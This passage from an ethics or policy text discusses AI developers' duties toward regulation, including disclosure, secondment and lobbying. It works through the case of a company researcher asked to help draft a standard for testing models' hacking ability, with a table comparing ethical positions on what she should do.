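A middle view is that developers should contribute to rules but leave the decisions to others, rather than having either a general duty to build institutions or a duty to keep away. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) takes roughly this position. It recommends that policymakers work out standards with academics, civil society and industry and write them into law with real penalties, instead of relying on companies to choose them.

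Disclosure is the duty that requires the least political skill from a developer. It has to include bad news, because the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed complained that companies withhold important facts about their models while publicising examples of responsible use. Letting companies choose what to disclose would make that problem worse.

Funding independent expertise would let governments and universities check what companies tell them. But funders can influence what researchers study, and several of the experts thought academic capture works this way. A company could reduce the danger by paying into a fund whose managers it did not appoint and could not dismiss. A tax would reduce it more reliably, and companies would have to pay it whether or not they felt a duty to.

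Staff seconded, or lent, to a public body bring knowledge that documents don't contain. Wei and colleagues heard that companies already help pay for some technical staff in government. The former congressional staffer said that such expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to adopt "the most extreme" forms of regulation. The experts may have prevented foolish rules or weakened good ones, and the remark doesn't show which. It would be safer for the government to pay seconded engineers' salaries and keep them away from decisions about their own employers.

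A company can't claim that it lacks the skill to refrain from lobbying against oversight. But some bills deserve opposition. A company that fights a badly written testing requirement may be defending oversight or defending itself, and it will say it is defending oversight in either case. A more practical duty would be to tell legislators in private what the company tells the public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

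### A safety researcher and a testing standard

Suppose a researcher at a frontier company tests new models for hacking ability. A public standards body asks her to spend one day a week for three months helping to draft a standard for such tests. The current draft gives a model one hour to break into a practice network. She has seen models, including her company's next product, fail after an hour but succeed after forty. A forty-hour test would detect that product's hacking ability, but it would also cost far more to run. Her employer could afford that, though some smaller rivals could not.

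| Position | What the researcher should do |
|---|---|
| Young's shared responsibility | Accept, or do comparable work, and recruit colleagues at other companies |
| Douglas's duty of care | At least make sure that the body learns what a one-hour test misses; leave the drafting to its staff if they can do it well |
| Only elected governments have authority | Explain what each test detects, and let officials decide how much danger to accept |
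| Technical skill is not political skill | Write the test procedure and decline to write the legal text |
| Employees have little power | Ask for permission; if executives refuse, most of the responsibility is theirs |
| The capture objection | Decline for as long as she works for the company |
| Contributing without deciding | Provide evidence, declare her employer's interest and take no vote |

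Douglas's duty of care conflicts most sharply with the capture objection. If the researcher declines because she doesn't want to serve her employer, the one-hour test may stay in use and her employer's dangerous model will pass it, so declining can also help the industry. A defender of the capture objection could answer that the body should hire someone independent to find the flaw. That would be better if the body had the money and could find such a person before the model's release.

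If she accepts, she still has to choose how to help. Tran and colleagues borrow a distinction between an issue advocate, who brings evidence for one policy, and an honest broker, who brings evidence that widens the range of options. As an issue advocate she would argue for forty hours of testing, while as an honest broker she would set out what tests of one, ten and forty hours detect, what they cost, and which companies each would burden. She would also disclose that the longest test might help her own employer against smaller rivals.

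The role of honest broker suits her better, but it doesn't fully separate contributing to a decision from making it. Even a seemingly technical choice, such as the length of a test, determines which models pass. If she never mentions a twenty-hour test, the officials may never consider one. They can protect themselves by asking a second expert, preferably from outside the industry, to propose options before they see hers.

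Her company might let her join the drafting but forbid her to reveal what its next model did after forty hours. She could not then give honest advice on the length of the test, because the committee would take her silence to mean that one hour was enough. She should tell its members that she can't take part in that discussion, even though some of them will guess why.
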